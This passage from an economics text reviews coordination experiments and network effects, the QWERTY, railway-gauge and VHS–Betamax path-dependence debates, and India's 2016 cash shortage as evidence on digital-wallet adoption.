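At the low price, people had almost no trouble coordinating. In the first round 86 percent bought, and in the second 97 percent. At the high price, about half the members of 12 of the 14 groups bought in the first round, but sales in those groups then fell to zero or nearly zero. In one of the other two groups, between two and four people kept buying, and in the other, all seven were buying by the eighth round.

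Both results are consistent with the view that payoffs determine which equilibrium people reach. If a person thinks that every number of other buyers, from zero to six, is equally likely, the product's expected value to them is the average of the seven figures in the table, which is 100. They should therefore buy at a price of 30 but not at 170, even though all seven people would gain from buying together at any price below 230.

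Earlier success at a low price did not help groups coordinate at a higher one. Ten groups played at the low price first, and all ten failed when the price rose. This seems to conflict with Weber's results, but Weber's groups usually had to absorb one newcomer at a time, whereas the price change suddenly raised the number of other buyers each person needed from two to five.

A later article from the same project, Ruffle, Weiss and Etziony (2015), *The role of critical mass in establishing a successful network market*, also finds that earlier success does not help if the critical mass is high enough, and neither does a lower price that improves the possible reward relative to the risk. The price result need not count against the payoff view. In the 2001 table, a seller could cut the price from 170 to 140 without changing the number of buyers needed, but 140 is still well above 100.

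### Buyers who differ

Six of Etziony and Weiss's groups also played a version in which people valued the product differently. At a price of 110, the five who valued it most could all gain if all five bought. The fifth needed the other four to buy, but the top three each needed only one other buyer, so the fifth could be fairly sure that those three would buy. Groups reached this equilibrium in over 70 percent of rounds.

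Etziony and Weiss conclude that a seller should subsidise the people who need the largest number of others to buy before they will, since everyone already expects the keenest people to buy. Rohlfs preferred to start with keen users because reluctant ones may leave when the subsidy ends. Etziony and Weiss did not test a subsidy, so their experiment cannot show which advice is better.

At a price of 180, only the two keenest people could gain by buying. If both bought, one gained 80 and the other 30, but either would lose 180 by buying alone. Buying was therefore worthwhile for the first only if they were at least 69 percent sure that the second would buy, and for the second only if they were at least 86 percent sure of the first. These percentages add up to more than 100, so risk dominance predicts that both will stay out. Yet in five of the six groups, both usually bought. In the sixth, one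 person bought alone for two rounds, losing the full price each time, and then nobody bought. Two people who meet repeatedly and need only each other can evidently accept more risk than risk dominance predicts, as the pairs in the lowest-effort game did.

### Testing the predicted cutoff

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, directly tested the theory that small private errors in people's information leave only one equilibrium. Groups of 15 people repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a simulated attack on a currency, which paid only if enough people attacked. In some sessions everyone saw the same figure for the state of the economy, and in others each person saw a slightly different estimate.

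The theory predicts that private estimates make a large difference, because several equilibria exist without them, but the observed difference was small. In both cases people mostly followed a cutoff, attacking when conditions were favourable enough. With shared information, the cutoffs lay between the predicted one and the efficient one, at which people attack whenever all would gain by attacking together. In the earlier example of a network worth 10 when full, where the theory gives a cutoff of 5, people would still join at costs somewhat above 5, but not as high as 10. With private information, the cutoffs were closer to the prediction.

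Cutoffs also moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. The theory's cutoff is supposed to depend on private information, but it was still useful for groups with shared information, which were about as predictable as the others. The theory therefore seems to be a better guide to how payoffs affect behaviour than to the importance of private information.

### Staying with a worse platform

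In the experiments so far, the alternative to coordinating was a safe choice. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, asked whether people get stuck on the worse of two platforms. Each market had four people, two of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. For the first five rounds only one platform was open, and for the next ten people could choose either. In one version, a person's payoff per round after the access fee was:

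| Who is on the platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| All four people | 9 | 7 |
| One person of each type | 7 | 5 |
| This person and both people of the other type | 10 | 8 |
| This person alone | 1 | 1 |

It is an equilibrium for everyone to use the worse platform, since a person who left alone would go from 7 to 1. But in 60 markets, people never got stuck there, even when the worse platform had opened first. "Somehow, the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem", Hossain and Morgan write in a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). (QWERTY is the usual keyboard layout, a much-disputed example of an inferior standard.)

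The payoffs help to explain this success. Only two people, one of each type, have to move to the better platform at the same time. If nobody follows, they still get 7 each, while the two left behind drop to 5.

In a 2009 post, the economist Tom Bozzo objected that the experiment lacked increasing returns of the kind that supposedly locked in the keyboard. The head start was also limited, because everyone could choose again in each round, so five rounds of monopoly created a habit but no installed base. In Arthur's model, earlier buyers keep their machines and each purchase improves the technology. Hossain and Morgan's results are evidence that expectations alone will not keep a small group on a worse platform, but the experiment did not test Arthur's kind of lock-in.

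Even the narrower result depends on the exact payoffs. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students and obtained almost perfect coordination with the original payoffs. They then raised a single payoff, the 8 in the table, to 19. A person gets this amount only by being on the worse platform with both people of the other type and no rival, which is not an equilibrium because the rival would gain by joining. The change did not affect the equilibria in which people make definite choices, and the better platform remained risk dominant. Yet in the last ten rounds, people chose the better platform less than 30 percent of the time.

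These markets did not settle on the worse platform either. In the final set of rounds, people changed platforms 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland attribute this switching to people returning to choices that have paid well before, so that an occasional payoff of 19 keeps drawing them to the worse platform. The change also brought the platforms' expected payoffs much closer together at the start. Someone who thinks each of the other three people is equally likely to choose either platform expects 5.4 from the better one. The same person expects 3.9 from the worse one under the original payoffs and 5.25 under the new ones.

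A head start also mattered somewhat. When the worse platform had opened first, people were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the original payoffs and 11 points less likely under the new ones, though the first estimate is less certain. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. But Heggedal and Helland point out an exception in that article, where the better platform's share stayed between about 50 and 60 percent when risk dominance favoured the worse one.

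### How many people it takes to change a convention

Some experiments start with a group that has already coordinated and add people who refuse to follow its convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, paired people online, showed them a picture of a face, and paid them if they gave it the same name. Each person saw only the results of their own pairings. Once a group of roughly 20 to 30 people had settled on a name, the experimenters introduced a committed minority who always used a different one. The minority overturned the convention only when it made up about a quarter of the group or more.

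The 25 percent figure depends on the details of this game. Both names paid the same, so a player who knew what everyone was using would switch only after more than half the group had. A smaller minority can win because people judge from a few recent encounters. Suppose everyone outside the committed minority uses the name that most of their last twelve partners used. If the minority is 25 percent of the group, each of the others has about a 1.4 percent chance at any time of having met mostly the new name, compared with less than 0.1 percent if the minority is 15 percent. With the larger minority, some people switch over many rounds, which makes others more likely to switch.

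The threshold changes if people care which convention they use. Suppose a mismatch costs 10 and the new convention is worth an extra *b* to anyone who uses it. If a share *s* of the others use it, switching is worthwhile when

*s* > 1/2 − *b*/20.

The threshold is 50 percent when *b* is 0, 25 percent when it is 5, and only 10 percent when it is 8.

In the experiments reported in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), people's preferences shifted gradually towards a new convention, but anyone who adopted it early paid a penalty for not matching the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon the old convention. Many groups kept it after it had become harmful. This happened even when the members set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups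 did change when their members were helped to understand that others would also gain from it.

A seller therefore cannot assume that signing up a quarter of the population is enough. In Rohlfs's example, a quarter is above the threshold at a price of 0.16 and well below it at 0.24. In Etziony and Weiss's market, the threshold was three buyers out of seven at one price and six out of seven at the other. Centola's minority also never gave up, but customers who are losing money usually do.

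### Why some groups succeed and others fail

The results look less contradictory when we compare what a person loses by being the only one to try for the best outcome with what they gain if everybody tries. The table shows both amounts, measured from the safe choice, except in Devetag's game, where they are measured from a group that has settled on 3.

| Experiment | People | Loss if alone | Gain if all join | Groups that succeeded |
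|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort, large groups | 14–16 | $0.60 | $0.60 | 0 of 7 |
| Lowest effort, fixed pairs | 2 | $0.60 | $0.60 | 12 of 14 |
| Network product, price 170 | 7 | 170 | 60 | 1 of 14 |
| Network product, price 30 | 7 | 30 | 200 | Nearly all |
| Choice of thresholds, all choices visible | 7 | 3 points | 4 points | 7 of 12 |

Payoffs explain the difference in results between the two prices of the network product, since the people and the information were the same at both. Payoffs cannot explain the difference between pairs and large groups in the lowest-effort game, where the amounts were the same but each player in a large group had to trust more people. Feedback explains the results in Devetag's game, where no group reached the best outcome without seeing everyone's choices.

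The size of each step also matters. Devetag's review describes a later median game in which groups of seven chose among 100 levels instead of seven. Some groups moved up towards the efficient outcome, which had never happened in the original version. Van Huyck and colleagues attributed this to the lower cost of trying a slightly higher number. Other experiments in the review found that people coordinated better in the lowest-effort game when they had more rounds or when a mistaken choice cost less.

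These conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory than in many markets. Most of the successful groups could try again within minutes, for small sums, with the same few people. Someone who builds a factory or buys a machine that will last ten years cannot learn by repeated trial in the same way.

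## Have markets stayed with inferior technologies, and was it a loss?

The QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row, is the standard example of a market that stayed with an inferior technology. The example combines the claim that a better keyboard exists with the claim that people would have gained by switching to it, even after paying the costs of the change. The evidence for a much better keyboard is poor, and even if one exists, the second claim does not follow.

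### David's account of the keyboard

The economic historian Paul David brought the story into economics with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The paper begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key on Sholes's machine swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, and the typebars tended to jam when the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and made the last changes to the layout. The machine cost $125 and sold slowly, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s.

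By then, inventors had found ways to build typewriters without typebars. Two successful makers used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typebar-free machines began offering QWERTY as well.

David gives three reasons why QWERTY prevailed. The first is technical interrelatedness, which means that an office's typewriters and a typist's training are useful only if they share a layout. The second is economies of scale. As more typists learned QWERTY, its machines became more attractive to employers, which in turn made the layout more attractive to learn. The third is that typists could not easily undo their training once they had learned touch typing, or typing from memory, which arrived in the late 1880s and developed on Remington's machines. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply,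 so they adopted the layout typists already knew. David compares the process to Arthur's model of competing technologies.

For the result to be a mistake, a better layout must also have existed. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented an alternative in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He concludes that competition pushed the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system", and that separate decisions by typists and employers kept it there.

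### The Navy trial and later tests

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They recount their search for the Navy report in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Neither the Navy's library nor the National Archives could produce it, and they eventually found a copy with a group that promotes the Dvorak keyboard from the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. The 1944 trial compared two groups:

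| | Retrained on Dvorak | Further trained on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| Typists | 14 | 18 |
| Starting speed (words a minute) | 32 | 29 |
| Reported gain in speed | 75% | 28% |
| Basis for the gain | First and last tests | Averages of the first four and last four tests |

The last row matters because people improve from one test to the next, so averaging the first four tests overstates the starting speed and averaging the last four understates the final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the first effect alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Correcting for it would nearly double the 28 percent gain, which would narrow the gap with Dvorak but not close it.

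The groups may also have differed from the start. The Dvorak typists had well above average dexterity but typed slowly, so they had unusual room to improve on any keyboard. The report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY typists and does not explain how the Navy chose them. Dvorak, who held the patent, ran the trial while serving in the Navy, according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, say the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters because of the report, but the Treasury blocked the order.

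Strong ran a better controlled test for the US government, published in 1956. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. The Navy's group took 52 hours, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*. Strong's typists then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to give its typists more training on the keyboard they already knew. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of distorting the record themselves, partly by leaving out facts about Strong.

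Results from other tests fall between the two sides' claims. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training, and typists in an Oregon State University study had reached 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group the same training on QWERTY. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4 percent better. Liebowitz and Margolis cite estimates of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent from other research.

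An advantage of this size is worth having, but it takes a long time to make up for the hours spent retraining. If a typist gives up 100 hours of paid work to retrain, a 5 percent advantage makes up the lost output after 2,000 hours of typing. That is about a year for a full-time typist and eight years for someone who types for an hour each working day. At 2.3 percent, a full-time typist needs more than two years, and at 6.2 percent, about ten months. These figures ignore how much the typist would have improved with 100 hours of training on QWERTY.

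Beginners have no old skill to lose, so even a 2 percent advantage would be a good reason for them to learn Dvorak if every employer had Dvorak machines. David's explanation therefore applies best to them. It applies much less now that computers can change layouts in software, yet few people have switched. That may be partly due to schools and shared equipment, but a large advantage would probably have attracted more people.

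### Whether the layout was an accident

Galbraith and Kay argue that Sholes chose the layout for a good reason, to reduce jamming. Only neighbouring typebars tended to jam. With 26 letters among 44 typebars, some letters had to be neighbours, so he chose neighbours that rarely occur together in English. A's neighbours, for example, were Q and Z. On a machine of the 1870s, QWERTY was clearly better than Dvorak's layout. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a typist would strike neighbouring typebars in succession only 146 times with QWERTY, but 2,358 times with Dvorak's.

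The count is stronger evidence than the inventors' papers. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 documents belonging to Sholes and a partner, James Densmore, and found only a few minor remarks about the keyboard. They think the two men were protecting a trade secret. But the men may instead have written little about the layout because they considered it unimportant. Densmore wrote in 1872, after trying a new version, that the change made "little or no difference".

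Typewriters that printed in full view of the typist later made this solution obsolete. Kay (2012), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had concluded that QWERTY was close to the best answer to a serious but temporary problem, and that this strongly supported David and Arthur's view of its history. Galbraith and Kay reject that view because they think QWERTY survived on its merits. They point out that many common letter combinations in QWERTY use alternating hands, which is faster than using one hand. However, they compared it with only a few rival layouts and ten rearrangements that would also have avoided jams, using ten pairs and five triples of letters. They also cite a broader analysis of finger movements, which slightly favours Dvorak. Kay also found that variants such as the French AZERTY were efficient adaptations to local needs. This suggests that QWERTY was not copied blindly,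 but it does not show that the variants are the best layouts for a computer.

David had defined a historical accident differently in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). It can be a deliberate and perfectly rational choice, as long as the people who made it were not considering the consequences that matter to us now. Sholes wanted to stop typebars from jamming, and had no reason to think about computers. On this definition, good design in 1873 is compatible with path dependence. David asks for evidence that several stable paths were open and that those who settled on one did so for reasons unrelated to its later effects.

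Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that QWERTY won by luck. Popular histories attribute much of its success to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, which Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist of the day, won on a QWERTY Remington. Such contests were common, and typists also competed on other keyboards. Thomas Osborne reached 126 words a minute in Toronto that August on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, while McGurrin won in New York the same month with 95.8. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that rival keyboards had a fair chance and could not beat QWERTY. But if the rivals were about equally good, small events could easily have decided between them, as they do in Arthur's model when technologies are closely matched. The contests are better evidence against a large loss from adopting QWERTY than against path dependence.

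### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a 1995 article, put names to the earlier point that path dependence need not mean an avoidable loss:

| Degree | What happens | Is it a market failure? |
|---|---|---|
| First | The early choice persists but does no harm | No |
| Second | People later regret the choice, but could not have known better when they made it | No |
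| Third | People knew or could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it | Yes |

Only the third is a market failure, because it is the only case in which someone could have done better. A government that knows no more than buyers would make the same mistakes. Once people have bought equipment or learned a skill, switching to the better option can cost more than it is worth.

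Nobody in the 1890s could have chosen Dvorak's layout, because it did not exist. Adopting QWERTY was therefore at worst a second-degree case. Staying with QWERTY today is a third-degree case only if the gain from changing exceeds the cost, so the Navy's ten-day figure was very important to David's argument. If recovering the cost takes a year or more of full-time typing, experienced typists are probably right to stay with QWERTY.

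Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree errors are rare, because anyone who knows of a better path can make money by leading others to it. They also count the cost of organising a change like any other cost, so they see no failure if getting everyone to agree would cost more than the change would gain them.

David regards this argument as circular, since it implies that markets cannot fail because they would already have corrected any failure. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change keyboards. David answers that the profitable choice for a firm depends on the equipment and skills inherited from the past, and may not be the best choice for everyone.

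Still, McCloskey's question is a fair test of the Navy's figure, because a large company buys its own machines and can train its own staff. David notes that employers hesitate to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere, but with a ten-day payback, workers would need to stay for only a couple of weeks. The test is little use for judging a 5 percent advantage, because a company might never recover the cost of training if its typists leave within a year.

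The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. David asks why the critics should not have to show that the losses are small. Liebowitz and Margolis want to see a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed its costs. Their standard seems right for deciding whether to force a change, but if no one can meet it, that does not prove the market chose well.

### Railway gauges

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. Trains cannot normally run from one gauge to another, so connecting lines benefit from sharing a gauge. *Path Dependence* notes that new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another, and that existing railways were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did too.

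Suppose two connecting railways use a narrow gauge. A wider one would be worth £6m to each, conversion would cost each £4m, and different gauges at the junction would cost each £5m. One railway's net gain is then:

| | Both convert | Only this one converts | Only the other converts | Neither converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | £2m | −£3m | −£5m | £0 |

If neither company converts, the result is a coordination failure. The two companies can sign a contract to convert, so the failure would be a third-degree error if the contract cost less than the £4m they would gain in total. If conversion cost £7m each, both would lose £1m by converting, and they would be right to keep the worse gauge.

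Agreement is harder among thirty companies. If negotiating would cost more than the wider gauge is worth, the companies have no feasible private remedy. But a law that set one date for everyone to switch might be cheaper, in which case there would be a market failure even by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

Railway gauges are good evidence of path dependence, because the engineers' preferences show that companies knew of alternatives and still followed their neighbours. They are weaker evidence of a loss, because those preferences do not measure how much a different gauge would have earned, and a railway that matched its neighbours could immediately carry through traffic.

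### VHS and Betamax

The contest between the video cassette formats VHS and Betamax is a more direct test, because Betamax started first and lost. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis quote a 1990 article in which Arthur wrote that both formats appeared at about the same time with roughly equal market shares. Arthur added that if Betamax was technically superior, as some claimed, the market had not chosen the best outcome.

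Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with cassettes that recorded for one hour. It offered the format to two other Japanese companies, Matsushita and its subsidiary JVC, but JVC was developing VHS, with a larger cassette that held two hours. Sony thought people wanted a cassette the size of a paperback. Matsushita had seen an earlier machine fail and blamed the machine's half-hour tapes. Sony had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, until the American company RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977.

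RCA's VHS machine recorded for four hours and cost $1,000. Betamax had reached two hours by then, and Zenith, which sold Betamax machines under its own name, cut its price to $996. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. It led by more than two to one in mid-1979, and Betamax's share of world sales had fallen to 12 percent by 1983. Betamax's admirers remember it as having the better picture, but tests from the time give little support for this. In four reviews, a consumer magazine preferred the VHS picture twice and the Betamax picture once, and found no difference in the other.

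VHS overcame Betamax's head start by offering the longer playing time buyers wanted, which counts against the idea that an early lead is always decisive. The lead was fairly small, though, because most households that would eventually own a recorder had not yet bought one. Playing time also doesn't seem to explain the whole result. By the early 1980s Betamax could record for five hours, long enough for almost any film, but it continued to lose ground. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. People wanted to exchange tapes and rent films, so the market probably did tip, but towards the format that most buyers already preferred. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that staying with Betamax might not have done much harm either.

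### Why it can be efficient to keep a worse standard

As others bought VHS, Betamax owners had fewer people to exchange tapes with. Farrell and Saloner described this kind of loss to a technology's existing users. Guimaraes and Pereira (2016), in *QWERTY is efficient*, show that this loss can make it efficient to keep a worse standard. They also find that users may abandon a worse standard too soon.

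Guimaraes and colleagues give the formulas, using their model from the discussion of payoffs, again with very small random changes in conditions. As before, *d* is the average number of chances to switch each year and *r* is the interest rate. Now *n* is the share of people using the new standard, and the network effects are equal: each standard is worth *g*/2 more a year to a user if everyone uses it than if nobody does. People with a chance to choose pick the new standard if its yearly advantage in quality, apart from the number of users, is greater than

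[*gr*/(*r* + 2*d*)](1/2 − *n*).

Now imagine a planner who wants the highest total value for all users, with future value discounted at the same interest rate. The planner can move people only when they would have had a chance to switch anyway. This planner requires exactly twice the advantage:

[*gr*/(*r* + 2*d*)](1 − 2*n*).

With the earlier values of *g* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.05, if everyone uses the old standard, people start to leave it once the new one is better by 0.024 a year. The planner would wait until it was better by 0.048 a year.

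Suppose the advantage is 0.03. The first person to switch gains about 0.011 in present value before the next chance to choose, because others soon follow. But while a share *n* has switched, users lose *n*(1 − *n*) a year per head of population because they are split between two networks, and this loss peaks at 0.25 a year when half have switched. Over the whole change, the loss has a present value of 0.87 per head, while the gain from better quality, counted forever, is worth 0.55. The people who switch ignore most of the loss because it falls on those who have not yet had a chance to follow. Farrell and Saloner called this kind of switch excess momentum.

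If users have stayed with a worse standard under these conditions, the planner would have stayed with it too. Guimaraes and Pereira therefore conclude that QWERTY's survival is efficient even if Dvorak is better. Their result concerns a standard that everyone already uses, so it does not show whether typists and manufacturers chose well in the 1890s.

### When the alternative has no network

The result reverses if people who stay out get no benefit from one another. For example, someone without a telephone is no worse off when a neighbour who also had none gets one. As in the discussion of payoffs, the whole network effect *g* then belongs to the new network, and people start joining an empty one only if its net cost is below 0.476 a year. The planner would start the network at any net cost below 0.952, twice as high.

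At a net cost of 0.8, each member of a full network gains 0.2 a year. The first person to join would lose about 0.59 before the next chance to leave, even if everyone else joined as soon as they could. Yet the population would gain 2.77 per head in present value if the network grew. Early members lose while the network is small, and most of the benefit goes to people who join later. A market can therefore start too late, or never, even when users would be too quick to replace an existing standard.

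Both differences remain if people can switch less often:

| Average wait for a chance to switch | Advantage needed to leave an old standard: users | Planner | Highest net cost for starting a new network: users | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.952 |
| 10 years | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 20 years | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

A new network would not always need permanent support. In the two-year case, users stay in a full network at a net cost of up to 0.524, so temporary support could be enough at net costs between 0.476 and 0.524. Between 0.524 and 0.952, the planner would want the network to exist, but users would leave once support ended.

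Guimaraes and colleagues find a similar shortfall when firms decide whether to invest in better equipment. Each firm's investment raises demand for every other firm's products, so even firms that do not invest benefit. In their model, a subsidy equal to a fixed share of the investment cost, the same in slumps and booms, corrects the problem. If a 1 percent rise in a firm's price would reduce its sales by 5 percent, the right share is one fifth.

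### What would change these results

The case for keeping an old standard depends heavily on the two standards having equal network effects. The formulas imply that if everyone uses the old standard, users move too late whenever the new standard's network effect is stronger by more than a fraction *r*/*d*. That threshold is only 10 percent in the two-year example and 50 percent with a ten-year wait. A new standard may therefore need help, even when it replaces an old one, if its users benefit one another much more than the old standard's users did.

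The planner's patience matters too. If users discount the future at 5 percent a year but the planner discounts it at less than about 2.4 percent, the planner would leave the old standard before they do. The model also assumes that a technology does not improve as more people use it. If it did, as it does in Arthur's model, early users would help later ones without being paid for it, which would be another reason to move sooner.

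Keyboards fit the model less well than they used to. A computer can use either layout, so one person's choice hardly affects anyone else's. As the network effect shrinks, both thresholds approach zero, and users and the planner would leave QWERTY for almost any improvement if switching took no effort. The model leaves out the effort of retraining, which is probably the main obstacle for someone who already types well.

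The reversal holds for a new network only if outsiders lose little when others join. If people already rely on one another through an older arrangement, the planner must also count what they lose when others leave it. With *g* still equal to 1 and everyone using the older arrangement, users would start the new network too soon if more than about 0.476 of that total belonged to the older one.

All these comparisons also assume that small random changes leave only one equilibrium. Without such changes, pessimism could keep everyone on the old standard in the two-year example until the new one was better by 0.5, more than ten times the advantage at which the planner would move. Pessimism could also keep a new network empty at any positive net cost. An inferior standard that survives because people do not expect others to move could then be an avoidable loss.

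## Do temporary pushes last? Evidence from payments and other network technologies

If people stay with an old technology only because nobody expects anyone else to leave it, a short push might be enough to move them for good. Payment systems are a good place to test this because a payment method is of little use to shops unless their customers use it, or to customers unless shops accept it. In November 2016 the Indian government withdrew most of the country's cash overnight and without warning, which gave people a strong reason to pay electronically for about two months. Some districts were affected much more than others, so researchers could check whether people kept paying electronically once that reason was gone.

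### Why network effects are hard to measure

People often adopt a technology soon after their friends do. Björkegren and Karaca (2020), who studied mobile phones in Rwanda, point out that this can be a network effect, in which a friend's phone makes one's own more useful, but that it can also happen without one, because friends have similar traits or live in similar conditions.

Similarity between friends can look like a network effect, even when friends don't influence one another. Suppose 60 percent of people under 30 buy a device and 20 percent of older people do, whatever their friends decide. Suppose everyone has one friend, who is in the same age group, and half of these pairs are young. Then 50 percent of people whose friend owns the device own one too, compared with 33 percent of people whose friend does not. A researcher who didn't know people's ages could easily conclude that friends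 were influencing one another.

Some of the earliest estimates concerned fax machines and telex, a network for sending typed messages. Luís Cabral and António Leite studied the Portuguese telex service in 1992, and Nicholas Economides and Charles Himmelberg studied American fax machines in 1995. Both studies found that demand rose with the number of existing users. But national totals show only one sequence of events in each country. Fax machines became cheaper and better while their number grew, so it is hard to tell how much each of these changes contributed to sales.

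A temporary push can have lasting effects even without a network effect. Suppose a payment service costs a shop £50 to set up and then saves it £2 a year, however many others use it. At an interest rate of 5 percent, those savings are worth £40, so no shop joins. If a cash shortage briefly made the service worth another £30, every shop would join, and all of them would stay after the shortage because they had already paid the £50. However, no more shops would join once cash returned. If new shops do keep joining, a more likely explanation is that the earlier ones have made the service more valuable.

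A network effect does not imply several equilibria. In Rohlfs's telephone example, there is only one equilibrium at a price of 0.26. A short push can also have a lasting effect even when small random changes in conditions leave only one equilibrium path.

### India's cash shortage

On the evening of 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India's two largest banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4 percent of the cash in circulation by value. People had until the end of December to deposit the old notes, but banks did not have enough new ones and the central bank limited withdrawals. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November and kept falling in December. The supply was back to normal by February. Throughout this time, people could still spend the money in their bank accounts electronically.

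In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) used records from the country's largest digital wallet, an app that lets customers pay shops from their bank accounts. A merchant needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small merchants paid no fees. The number of transactions rose by more than 150 percent in the first week after the announcement and did not fall back when cash returned.

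The national figures could reflect other changes, such as the government's campaign for electronic payments. Crouzet and colleagues therefore compared districts with more and less severe cash shortages. New notes reached the public through bank branches that store currency for the central bank. People had more trouble getting cash in districts where the banks that ran these branches held a small share of deposits. This arrangement was decades old, so the government had not designed it with digital wallets in mind.

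A district one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage had a 20 percent larger increase in the number of merchants using the wallet and a 55 percent larger increase in the amount they took through it. More exposed districts also continued to gain more new merchants each month than less exposed ones through the spring of 2017, well after the shortage had ended. Set-up costs alone would not explain this continued difference.

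The more exposed districts were smaller and more rural, but Crouzet and colleagues found that, after adjusting for such differences, wallet use there had not been growing any faster before November. Household spending in these districts fell during the shortage, so a local boom is unlikely to explain the rise in wallet payments.

Most of the effect occurred in the two fifths of districts with the greatest exposure. The other districts responded about as little as the least exposed ones. A threshold would produce this pattern, but a mild shortage may also not have bothered people enough to change how they paid.

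### Fewer new users far from the existing ones

A push should also work better where a network already has users, because a smaller push is enough to reach the threshold. Crouzet and colleagues found that wallet use grew more in districts that had more users before the shortage, but this may be because more people there liked new technology. They therefore looked at each district's distance to the nearest of nine cities where the wallet was already common. People travel between districts, so a merchant near one of these cities can expect more customers who use the wallet.

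Among districts in the same state, an extra 50 kilometres of distance reduced the growth in wallet payments by 19 percent. The comparison controlled for distance to the state capital, so this was not just an effect of living far from any large city. Districts near the nine cities also did not take up mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans any faster than distant ones during the shortage. Near and distant districts could still have differed in some other way that affected only wallet use.

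Merchants may also have joined because they learned about the wallet from one another. That would explain why new merchants joined better than it explains why transactions by merchants who already had the app doubled between October 2016 and May 2017, with larger increases where the cash shortage had been worse. In an online survey of about 430 Indian adults who had started paying electronically, 75 percent cited growing use by shops or customers as a reason, 56 percent cited the lack of cash, and 44 percent cited what they had learned from friends and family. The merchants' behaviour is better evidence than the survey, because people who answer online surveys are probably keener on technology than most.

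Debit cards followed a different pattern. People who already had cards used them much more, but there was no clear increase in the number of new cards. To accept cards, a shop had to buy a terminal and pay fees, and two months without cash was perhaps too short to justify that.

### How large and how long a push has to be

Crouzet and colleagues also fitted a model to the data to estimate how much of the growth came from merchants' effects on one another. In the model, a merchant gets a chance to change payment method about every six months. They estimate that the wallet is 2.6 percent less profitable than cash if no other merchant accepts it and 3.6 percent more profitable if all the others do.

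The share of merchants using the wallet rose by about 6.5 percentage points by the end of May 2017. In the model, the increase would have been about 45 percent smaller without complementarities, and the share would already have been falling. The 45 percent estimate assumes that cash recovered nine tenths of its usefulness within 90 days. If people had remained wary of cash for longer, that wariness would explain part of the growth. With a recovery time of 240 days, complementarities account for only about 25 percent of the growth.

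The model also shows why the length of a push matters. Suppose a merchant expects nobody else to join. Let *g* be the wallet's normal disadvantage, *S* the initial fall in profits from cash, *v* the monthly rate at which the shortage fades, *k* the monthly rate at which chances to switch arrive, and *r* the interest rate. The merchant joins if

*S*/(*r* + *k* + *v*) > *g*/(*r* + *k*).

The left side is the present value of avoiding the shortage until the next chance to switch. The right side is the cost of having the less profitable method for the same length of time. Rearranging gives

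*S* > *g*[1 + *v*/(*r* + *k*)].

A shortage that fades quickly has to be severe to make joining worthwhile, because the merchant will probably still have the wallet after cash returns. With the estimated values (*g* = 0.026, *k* = 0.166, *r* = 0.009 and *v* = 0.77), profits from cash must fall by about 14 percent to make joining worthwhile, and the estimated fall was 21.5 percent. For roughly the first two weeks, then, the wallet was the better choice even for a merchant who expected to be its only user.

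The table compares the actual shortage with three others. The required falls come from the formula above, and the adoption figures come from Crouzet and colleagues.

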